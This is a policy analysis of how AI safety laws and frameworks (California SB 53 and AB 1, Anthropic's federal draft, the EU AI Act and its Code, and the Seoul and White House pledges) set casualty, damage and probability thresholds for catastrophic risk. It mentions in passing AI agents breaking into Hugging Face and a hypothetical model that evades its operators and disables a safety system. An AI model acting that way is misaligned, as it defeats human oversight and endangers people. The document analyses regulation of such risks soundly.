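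By September 2025 the figure in SB 53 was 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. The lower casualty figure isn't on the list, understandably, since it widened the bill, but the committee's discussion of the definition doesn't explain it either. The sentence about dire situations was gone. Perhaps supporters got the lower number in exchange for narrower wording elsewhere, but that is a guess.

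The enacted September version lowered the threshold from 100 deaths to 50, but its much narrower wording makes it harder to trigger for some kinds of harm. The July version counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the September version counts only harm from a single incident. If a cult made a nerve agent with a model's expert-level help and killed twelve people a week for ten weeks, the 120 deaths would come from one scheme and pass the July threshold. Under the September version, a court might treat each attack as a separate incident with twelve deaths, which is below the threshold. The July version also covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack, whereas the September version requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight.

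New York changed its threshold to 50 people in March 2026, when it adopted much of California's text, and Illinois used the same definition. The obvious motive was uniformity, so the shared figure is weak evidence that each of the three legislatures considered 50 and found it right.

### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that has no casualty figure of its own. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of "significant death, injury, or damage", and a footnote recommends a definition in line with SB 53. The framework is more specific about kinds of risk, naming biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

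Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also argues that the government should have legal authority to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. Under one of several options in the company's framework, an agency could act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation found that a developer's models posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with safeguards in place. To prevent overreach, the framework might require the agency to go to court, and it would bar the agency from relying on its own estimate of the risk.

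Anthropic's draft bill, leaked in October, used SB 53's figures, according to the definition quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Officials seeking a blocking order would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. According to TechSpot, an independent evaluator who found such a risk would report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal department or agency could suspend the model.

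Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, called this an "absurdly high bar" and said the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language came directly from California law and that the government would keep its other tools. He also conceded that it may be "time to re-evaluate thresholds".

Cimino is right about where the words came from, but they would have a different effect in the new bill. Under SB 53, a developer whose model poses a risk above the threshold has to write about it. Under the draft, that risk would be only the first of several things the government must prove before it can stop a release. Novara Media reports that the bill would also prevent states from enforcing tougher safety laws. The draft's threshold applies to harm that a model might do, so the government could seek an order against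 a model that had never hurt anyone. Some of the mockery is therefore misplaced, such as TechSpot's joke that killing 49 people apparently isn't a problem.

The Great American AI Act is a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far and finds that some of its transparency provisions come almost verbatim from SB 53. The draft would add licensed independent auditors and give the Commerce Department broad power to write detailed rules.

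The draft would also override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock considers this too great a concession as written. A state might be unable to lower its own casualty threshold during those three years, whatever happened. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced the draft by December, and that it could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

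| Text | Casualties | Damage | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "mass casualties" | at least $500 million | No release if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Safety policy before deployment |
| SB 53, July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | Published safety protocol, incident reports |
| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | Published safety framework, incident reports |
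| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | Court order blocking the model |

California's bills set a damage threshold of $500 million for a ban and later $1 billion for a duty to disclose, although one would expect a ban to require more harm. Anthropic's draft takes the figures from a disclosure law and uses them for a ban.

### One death or serious injury

On December 7, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would lower California's casualty threshold to one death or serious injury. Her reason, quoted in *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026), is that "models move faster than we expected". Wiener also supports a lower threshold. According to Lost Coast Outpost, he thinks the risks have become "so much more tangible" since 2024.

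Beyond disclosure, AB 1 would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would also assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and its Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, assuming its drafters will fix some technical problems. He notes that it would lower the computing threshold for covered models to 10^25 operations and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

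The new casualty figure would not have made the break-in at Hugging Face reportable, because nobody was hurt. AB 1 covers such cases separately by widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026. Developers would have to report them within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

The lower figure would have more effect on risk assessment. A developer that now considers only how its model might help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident would have to consider how it might help to kill or seriously injure one person. The lower figure would also remove most of the argument over what counts as a single incident, at least where people are hurt, because one casualty always belongs to one incident. The suicides that states have linked to chatbots would no longer be excluded for involving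 too few deaths in a single incident, but they would still fall outside the definition if the bill kept the present list of conduct.

### High, low or no threshold

A high threshold lets regulators focus on fewer reports and limits their power. An office that receives three reports a year can investigate each one, but an office that receives three thousand may just file them without investigating. An agency that can take a product away from millions of users should also have to point to something worse than a possible injury.

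Neither argument fits SB 53 well. The law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model, and an excess of reports has hardly been a problem so far. Bauer-Kahan's office says that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. A high threshold also works best where small accidents and large disasters have different causes, but with AI they may have the same cause. A model that evades its operators and disables a safety system could kill one person if installed in a workshop, or sixty if installed in a chemical plant.

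Single deaths are worth studying, and regulators in other fields already study them. American manufacturers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration when a device may have caused or contributed to one death or serious injury. Such events are not considered catastrophes, but regulators collect the reports because a defect that has hurt one patient may hurt many more.

A threshold of one casualty may no longer distinguish between models. Suppose that 100 million people use a model, and that each has a one-in-100-million chance per year of dying in an accident to which it materially contributes. If the accidents are independent, the expected toll is one death a year, and the chance of at least one death is about 63%. On casualties alone, almost any popular model would then pose a foreseeable risk of "catastrophe", as would most popular cars and ladders. The present threshold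 requires 51 casualties in one incident, so separate accidents cannot be added together to meet it. It therefore singles out dangers in which one failure hurts many people, which a threshold of one would not do.

Supporters of AB 1 can answer that the list of conduct would limit which harms count. If the definition still covered only weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control, a bad recipe or a wrong dosage wouldn't count, however many people used the model. That answer is reasonable, but it relies heavily on clauses whose meaning is already in doubt, especially the one on evading control.

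A legislature could also leave the number out, as SB 1047 did for casualties and Anthropic's framework did in June. Developers could not then argue that a plausible attack falls below the threshold because it would injure only 45 people, and nobody would have to defend a threshold of 50 over one of 49. But the developer would decide what is "significant" under a disclosure law, and it has an interest in a narrow reading. Officials would decide if the law let the government block models.

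Bullock describes how the federal government used its export control powers on June 12, 2026, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Those powers predate frontier AI and set no threshold for how severe its risks must be. Bullock takes no position on whether the decision was wise, but he objects that the company got no due process. The episode makes it easy to understand why Anthropic wants a fixed numerical threshold and a role for a judge. Its reasons aren't only self-interested, because a government that can block any model it considers dangerous can also block one for political reasons.

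Much of this disagreement comes from using one figure for several duties. Reporting an incident takes little effort, so a single casualty, or even a near miss, is enough to justify requiring it. An order to withdraw a model is burdensome and open to abuse, so a legislature could reasonably require a risk of mass harm before allowing one. AB 1 partly separates the two duties by giving loss-of-control incidents their own rule, while Anthropic's draft, with its borrowed figures, doesn't separate them.

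### Twenty million dollars a casualty

Dividing SB 53's property threshold by its casualty threshold gives an implied exchange rate:

$1 billion ÷ 50 = $20 million per casualty

The July 2025 version, with 100 casualties, implied $10 million. Legislators doubled the rate in two months and left the dollar figure alone.

US agencies put a dollar figure on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life, based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used $13.2 million for 2023 and raises the figure in most years as prices and incomes grow. At that value, $1 billion corresponds to about 76 deaths, roughly halfway between the two death thresholds that California tried.

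The comparison changes if the casualties are injuries, because the department values a "serious" injury at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million. On this scale, 51 deaths come to about $673 million and 51 serious injuries to about $71 million, yet both meet the casualty threshold. The law therefore gives harm to people more weight than an economist would, particularly when they survive. That choice is defensible, but nothing in the committee's discussion of the definition suggests that anyone made it deliberately.

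If AB 1 kept the $1 billion threshold for property damage but set the casualty threshold at one, the implied rate would be $1 billion per person. It would make little sense to treat the two thresholds as equivalent amounts of harm, because nearly any injury would meet the casualty threshold while only an economic disaster would meet the property threshold.

### How likely is too likely

These proposals differ on how severe an event must be, and none of their figures specifies how probable it must be. An asteroid strike could kill more than 50 people in any city tomorrow, but it is too unlikely for cities to keep their residents indoors.

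*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on estimated risk, which combines likelihood and severity. It gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators use two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public. Risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable.

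In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people in a single event should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. California's definition happens to use the same number of deaths.

| Rule | Event | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | No more than 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
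| UK nuclear, unacceptable | Death of a member of the public | Above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| UK nuclear, broadly acceptable | Death of a member of the public | Below 1 in 1 million per plant-year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | 50 or more deaths in one event | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 per year |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |

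Two developers might each assess the risk that their model will contribute to a nerve agent attack that kills 60 people. One might put the chance at one in 500 per year and the other at one in 500,000. Under the British criterion, the first risk is ten times the limit and the second is a hundredth of it. Under SB 53, both risks meet the severity threshold, but whether either is "material" is a matter of opinion, so the developers could lawfully describe them in much the same words.

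A limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each developer or to the whole industry. The British criterion applies to one major industrial activity, such as a chemical works. If five developers each stayed just below one in 5,000 per year, the combined chance of an attack would be almost one in 1,000 per year. A legislature that wanted a limit of one in 5,000 for the whole industry would have to limit each of the five to about one in 25,000.

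Legislatures have not written a probability into law mainly because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, as Koessler and colleagues point out. The valves and tanks in a chemical plant have known failure rates, but nobody has comparable records for terrorists who use chatbots. A strict limit would also give developers an incentive to produce low estimates, and somebody would have to decide how to weigh the harm against the benefits of a general-purpose technology.

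Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help decide which capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator accepts a one-in-5,000 chance per year of an attack with more than 50 casualties. Analysts estimate that 20 groups a year will attempt one, so each group's chance of success must stay below one in 100,000. Based on tests, they estimate that a new model would raise that chance to one in 10,000, which makes the yearly risk one in 500, ten times the limit. Safeguards that stopped 95% of the attempts would reduce the yearly risk to one in 10,000, which is below the limit, and the developer could release the model.

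People can dispute any number in that chain, but they can see which one they disagree with. SB 53 lets each developer decide what probability is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

### Scales with several levels

The UK government's National Risk Register compares emergencies such as floods, pandemics and terrorist attacks. It scores each risk for impact and likelihood on five-point scales rather than setting a single cutoff. In the 2023 edition, the top level of impact, "catastrophic", starts above 1,000 deaths. An event with 51 deaths, enough to meet California's threshold, would be in the middle level, "moderate". By that standard, California's threshold is too low to be called "catastrophic", though it is a sensible point at which to start planning.

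*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts, also has five levels. California's two thresholds are meant as alternatives, but they fall at different levels of this scale. Fifty-one casualties would be "substantial", a level that runs from 1 to 99, while a loss of $1 billion would be "severe", one level higher. The experts' scale is biased in the opposite direction from California's law. Dividing the top level's $100 billion by its one million deaths gives $100,000 per death, less than 1% of the Transportation Department's value. The study states that its levels might not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

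The study estimates the likelihood of harm at stated levels of severity, which the statutes do not. In three rounds in late 2025, the experts gave the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would reach each level of severity over the next five years. They read one another's anonymous reasons and could then revise their answers. They gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which organizations carry on as before and one in which they adopt pragmatic safety measures.

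If organizations carried on as before, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI with dangerous capabilities. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

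A 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year. That is roughly 100 times the British limit for an accident that kills 50 people, and the study's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times that number. If the experts are close to right, whether a definition sets its threshold at 50 or 100 casualties matters far less than whether anyone has to act on the probability.

One reason to discount the estimates is that they average personal judgments about events with no track record. The study itself presents them as a summary of expert belief rather than as calibrated frequencies. Another reason is that "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes, including the collapse of democratic norms. Some experts may have thought mainly of financial damage, and a single bad hurricane can do more than $100 billion of damage while killing far fewer than a million people.

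## Definitions without a casualty figure: the European Union and international pledges

The European Union (EU) regulates the most capable AI models without setting a threshold for deaths or damage. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, refers instead to "systemic risk", a term broad enough to cover harm to elections and civil rights. Developers have also made two sets of voluntary pledges without such a threshold, one at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and one at the White House in 2026.

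### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, sets four conditions for a systemic risk:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
2. It has a significant impact on the EU's market.
3. That impact comes from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
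4. It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, but gives no value for either.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models can do, so the threshold rises as models improve. If models from several years ago could write convincing scam emails, that risk isn't specific to today's most advanced models, however much money the victims lose. Showing that an older chatbot gives the same answer is therefore a good argument in Europe, but not under California's SB 53.

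The European approach has a sensible rationale, because restricting one model achieves little if dozens of others offer the same help. But a danger can then drop out of the definition because it has spread, even though it may be greater than ever.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws and the same as in California's new bill, AB 1. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance for these models. They say the core of the definition is its link to the most advanced capabilities, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have duties under it. They also warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the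 group small, for example by updating the threshold.

The definition covers public health but also includes a condition about the market, because the EU passed the Act largely under its powers over the internal market. Under that condition, a risk confined to Brazil would not be systemic in the EU's sense. An attack on people in Brazil could meet California's definition, which doesn't specify where the victims must live. The difference will seldom matter in practice, since a model that can help attackers in one country can usually help them in another.

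"Society as a whole" is the broadest of the protected interests. *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory passages (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), narrows it a little with examples that include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

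The value chain runs from a model's developer, through the firms that build products on the model, to the people who use those products. A flaw that a thousand products inherit from one model clearly spreads at scale. A nerve agent attack carried out with a model's help fits that description less easily, because one group has used one model once. The capability probably still spreads, since every product built on the model might give the same help to somebody else.

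### How the Code of Practice fills in the definition

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's obligations apply to developers whether or not they sign, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

Signatories must assess four risks for every model the Code covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first three closely resemble the conduct listed in the US state laws. Those laws have no equivalent of harmful manipulation, which means using AI to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

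Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list candidates from the types of risk in the Code, using what they know about their own model and similar ones, including past incidents and near misses. They then analyze each candidate's nature and sources and decide which are systemic. For instance, a developer might ask whether its model could introduce the same racial bias into thousands of companies' hiring software. It could conclude that this risk is systemic, or that it isn't, because older models would do the same and the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

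For each risk that remains on the list, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be numerical, with a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Two developers could use the word "high" for very different numbers of victims.

Each developer then decides how much risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

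Suppose a developer measures manipulation by how many people change their minds after talking to a model in a controlled test, compared with a skilled human campaigner. It sets tiers at one, two and five times the human result, and its new model scores 2.4, in the middle tier. The developer must already have described the safeguards needed at that tier, and must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for testing errors and later improvements to the model. Another developer could set its middle tier at three times the human result, require no extra safeguards for the same score, and still comply if its justification was good enough. Neither developer would have to estimate how many voters a model might mislead.

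A signatory to the Code may proceed with a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and reassess, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. SB 53, the California law, has no comparable rule about release. The Code is therefore stricter about what a developer must do when a risk is too high, but it lets the developer decide, at least at first, whether the risk is too high.

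The developer must, however, defend its choice of risk tiers in writing to experts at the Commission's AI Office. It must give the office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Before putting a model on the market, it must also submit a report explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold.

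METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, published a template framework (2025) that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR doesn't promise that the template satisfies either, but the template shows that one document can address both. Developers that sell in both the EU and California have a practical reason to write such a document, which would have to cover manipulation even though California doesn't require that.

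### Serious incidents

The AI Act has a separate definition for harm that has already happened. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
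- serious harm to property or the environment

In the earlier example of the miscalculating infusion pumps, the first patient's death is enough to make it a serious incident under the European definition, whereas sixty deaths might not count under the US state laws. The European definition does not list specific conduct or require the AI to act without human supervision, and the words "directly or indirectly" allow for other causes between the AI system and the harm.

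Under the clause on critical infrastructure, disruption counts as a harm in itself. The Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from another EU law, which covers the assets and systems needed for essential services such as energy, water, health care and banking. Whether an outage counts therefore depends on what the public would lose. If a furniture distributor loses its ordering system for a month and misses payroll, the outage is not a serious incident. A failure of the same software at a water utility could be one if it cuts off a city's water, even if the utility remains solvent.

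The word "irreversible" is hard to interpret. Engineers restored service after the three-day payment network outage discussed earlier, so on a strict reading the disruption was reversible. But almost every outage ends eventually, so on that reading the clause would cover little besides permanent destruction. A broader reading would ask whether the consequences were irreversible, as they would be for a patient who missed an operation or a shop that closed for good. That reading makes the clause more useful, but the text doesn't clearly support it, because "irreversible" describes the disruption and not its effects.

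The definition refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, while the Code's duties fall on the developers of models. A developer may be the last to hear about a death in a hospital that uses another company's product, even if the product is built on the developer's model. The Code notes that evidence about incidents is often scattered and easily lost, so it expects developers to set up ways of tracking that evidence in advance. It also states that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

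BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, gives reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days. A cybersecurity breach isn't one of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition, so it may be unclear whether a developer has to report a break-in that causes no further harm. The attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's five-day category better than the Act's definition. It might meet the definition if the agents' access to five customer datasets breached data protection law, which exists to protect a fundamental right.

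Under the Code, a signatory must reassess its framework if an incident or near miss suggests that the risks of one of its models are no longer acceptable. This applies even to near misses that aren't reportable, and to events involving a similar model as well as the signatory's own. After the Hugging Face attack, the requirement could have applied to OpenAI's competitors as well as to OpenAI. None of the US state laws explicitly requires a developer to respond to an incident at another company.

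### The Seoul commitments

At an international AI summit of governments and companies in Seoul on May 21 and 22, 2024, leading developers agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others had joined by February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks "intolerable". It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

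The Seoul commitments leave each company to decide what risk is intolerable. Britain's Health and Safety Executive attaches a number of deaths and a frequency to that word, but the commitments include neither. One company could treat the risk as intolerable once a model helps a novice make a known nerve agent, while another could wait until a model can design a new pathogen. The second company could then release a model that the first could not, and both would be complying with the commitments.

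Governments at the Seoul summit seem to have recognized this gap. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks", including by helping people build biological or chemical weapons. The ministers didn't set any thresholds at the summit.

### The White House Joint Commitment

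On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a two-page pledge at the White House. The pledge is called both the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "superintelligence" here is simply President Trump's preferred name for AI. The word ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human.

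*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The named risk areas are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes a further promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

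The accord gives much more detail about who should check a company's controls than about what those controls should prevent. None of the four layers includes a severity threshold or a level of acceptable risk. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company's monitoring for biological threats works as designed, even if the company had designed it to ignore any attack with fewer than a million victims. The areas the accord names do not include nuclear weapons, elections or civil rights. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that company representatives will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so more detail may follow.

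The promise about hacking is more useful because it has no threshold. The Hugging Face attack would clearly have broken it, although nobody could have penalized OpenAI. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Duball found in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation but finds that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

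### A year-long influence campaign

Suppose a political consultancy uses a frontier model to run 20,000 fake accounts for a year. The consultancy uses the accounts to befriend voters in the United States and several EU countries, learn each voter's worries, and persuade many of them with invented stories to stay home on election day. Its staff direct the operation throughout. Nobody dies or loses any property.

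| Rule | Does the campaign count? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws, catastrophic risk | No | No casualties or property damage |
| US state laws, critical safety incident | Almost certainly not | The model deceived voters, not its developer |
| EU, systemic risk | Probably | Signatories must assess harmful manipulation |
| EU, serious incident | Perhaps | Whether anyone breached an EU law protecting fundamental rights |
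| Seoul commitments | Depends on the developer | Whether its thresholds cover manipulation |
| White House accord | Apparently not | Elections are not a named area of risk |

The campaign would clearly fall outside the US state laws' definitions of catastrophic risk, even if it had destroyed $2 billion of property. The conduct they list doesn't include persuasion, people were supervising the model, and a court would struggle to treat a year of separate conversations as a single incident. A large frontier developer could lawfully publish a safety framework that never mentions such campaigns.

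The harm itself easily fits the EU definition, since it affects democratic processes, which Recital 110 mentions, and spreads through thousands of accounts. It is less clear whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. If the consultancy mainly needed large amounts of fluent text, a much older model would have been enough, and the developer could argue that its new model added nothing. If the campaign worked because the model could keep up a convincing friendship for months and adapt to each voter, the risk is specific to advanced models. A signatory to the Code can't skip the assessment by arguing that its model added nothing, because the Code requires it to assess manipulation, but it can use that argument to justify a lenient tier.

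The Code requires the developer to have considered this kind of campaign before release and judged the remaining risk acceptable. If it did so carefully and the consultancy got past reasonable safeguards anyway, the developer may not have breached anything, even if the risk counts as "systemic".

Whether the campaign is a serious incident depends on details that have little to do with its effect on the election. Lying to voters isn't itself a listed outcome. The campaign could qualify if its accounts recorded people's political opinions without a lawful basis, because that would breach data protection law, but it might not if it told the same lies without keeping records. It might also qualify under the AI Act's ban on some manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, though someone would have to prove that not voting significantly harmed the voter.

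### Broader reach, less certainty

The European wording handles gradual harm better than a casualty count because it doesn't require a single incident. A developer can consider the 24,000 bank frauds discussed earlier as a total, without deciding how many incidents they were. Each suicide linked to a chatbot might count as a serious incident if the AI system led to it, even indirectly, and a pattern of such deaths could count as a risk to public health.

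The requirement of advanced capabilities narrows the definition somewhat. Older models could also encourage a vulnerable person or discriminate against job applicants, and many of the slow harms that most concern critics of casualty thresholds come from ordinary models in wide use. A developer can therefore argue that these risks aren't systemic, even though the Act sets no minimum number of victims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint that a focus on catastrophe marginalizes bias, privacy and misinformation still applies to the EU, though less than to California.

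Without a casualty figure, developers are less certain which risks a definition covers. Under California's SB 53, an attack with 40 casualties falls below the threshold for people and one with 60 is above it, while a European developer has only "significant impact" to go by. The difference is smaller than it looks, because SB 53 also leaves the developer to judge what is "foreseeable and material", and disputes about a real model will often be about probability. Still, critics in California can use the figure to challenge a company, for example by objecting that its framework ignores attacks that could injure 200 people, which the law plainly covers. In Europe, they have to argue that the company's idea of "acceptable" is wrong, usually with less evidence than the company has.

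Vague wording also gives officials discretion. Recital 110 treats the spread of false content as a possible systemic risk, and an AI Office under political pressure could use that to push developers to suppress opinions that are merely unpopular. Deaths are much harder to redefine for political purposes, which is an advantage of the American approach, especially where officials can withdraw a model.

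A casualty threshold can't cover every serious harm, because some serious harms kill no one. There is no obvious way to equate a manipulated election with 50 deaths, so a legislature that insisted on one figure for everything would either invent an equivalence or leave out the election, as the US states did. It would be more practical for the Commission to set a minimum severity for each compulsory risk, measured in casualties for weapons and perhaps in the number of people targeted for manipulation. Developers could still choose their own tiers above that minimum, but they could no longer call a model acceptable without saying how much harm they had in mind. The Code already allows numerical estimates, and the experts who led its drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years. A two-year schedule would make 2027 the first opportunity to add these minimums.

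## How AI developers define severe harm in their safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments left each developer to decide which risks are intolerable. Developers set out these decisions in their safety frameworks, which often refer to "severe" or "catastrophic" harm but rarely quantify either term.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the main exception. A footnote in the April 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition apparently still stands. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July, still quotes the April 2025 version. Also in May, OpenAI released the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses California's figures and explains how the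 company complies with the law.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, and expressly not as any statute defines it. Anthropic recommends SB 53's definition for federal law, but a voluntary policy doesn't need the same scope as a law. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "severe harm" throughout, but its glossary doesn't define it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes". xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models, mentions "significance and severity thresholds" without stating them.

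| Developer and document | Version | Wording | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | "severe harm" | "death or grave injury of thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | "severe harm", with California's figures as one example | "greater than 50 fatalities" | $1 billion of property damage or loss |
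| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | July 8, 2026 | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", as examples | no figure | no figure |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | April 17, 2026 | "severe harm" | no figure | no figure |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | April 2026 | "severe, large-scale outcomes" | none in its statement of scope | none in its statement of scope |
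| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | June 30, 2026 | "significant or severe outcomes" | no figure | no figure |

### The gap to the state laws

OpenAI's words have no exact lower limit. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the gap between its Preparedness Framework and the state laws is:

2,000 people ÷ 50 people = 40

$200 billion ÷ $1 billion = 200

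OpenAI's definition implies that $100 million in damage is equivalent to one casualty, a rate five times California's. A cyberattack that caused $150 billion in damage and hurt nobody would not meet OpenAI's definition, although the damage would be 150 times what California requires.

OpenAI's definition is also broader than California's because it isn't limited to listed kinds of conduct, doesn't require a single incident, and counts economic damage rather than only property damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI models raised that cost by half, the extra $250 billion a year would be severe harm on a natural reading of OpenAI's footnote, even if no single attack were large enough to meet California's threshold.

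The 1995 nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway shows how much these definitions differ. It killed 13 people and injured about 5,800, only around 50 of them severely. If a frontier model had given the attackers expert-level help, the attack would narrowly have met California's definition but fallen far short of OpenAI's, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries. It also would not have met the threshold that xAI (2025) used that August, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damages, unless the damages were far greater than one would expect from the casualties. The attack was also much smaller than Anthropic's examples of catastrophic risk, since it neither threatened human existence nor destabilized any global system.

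### Figures without reasons

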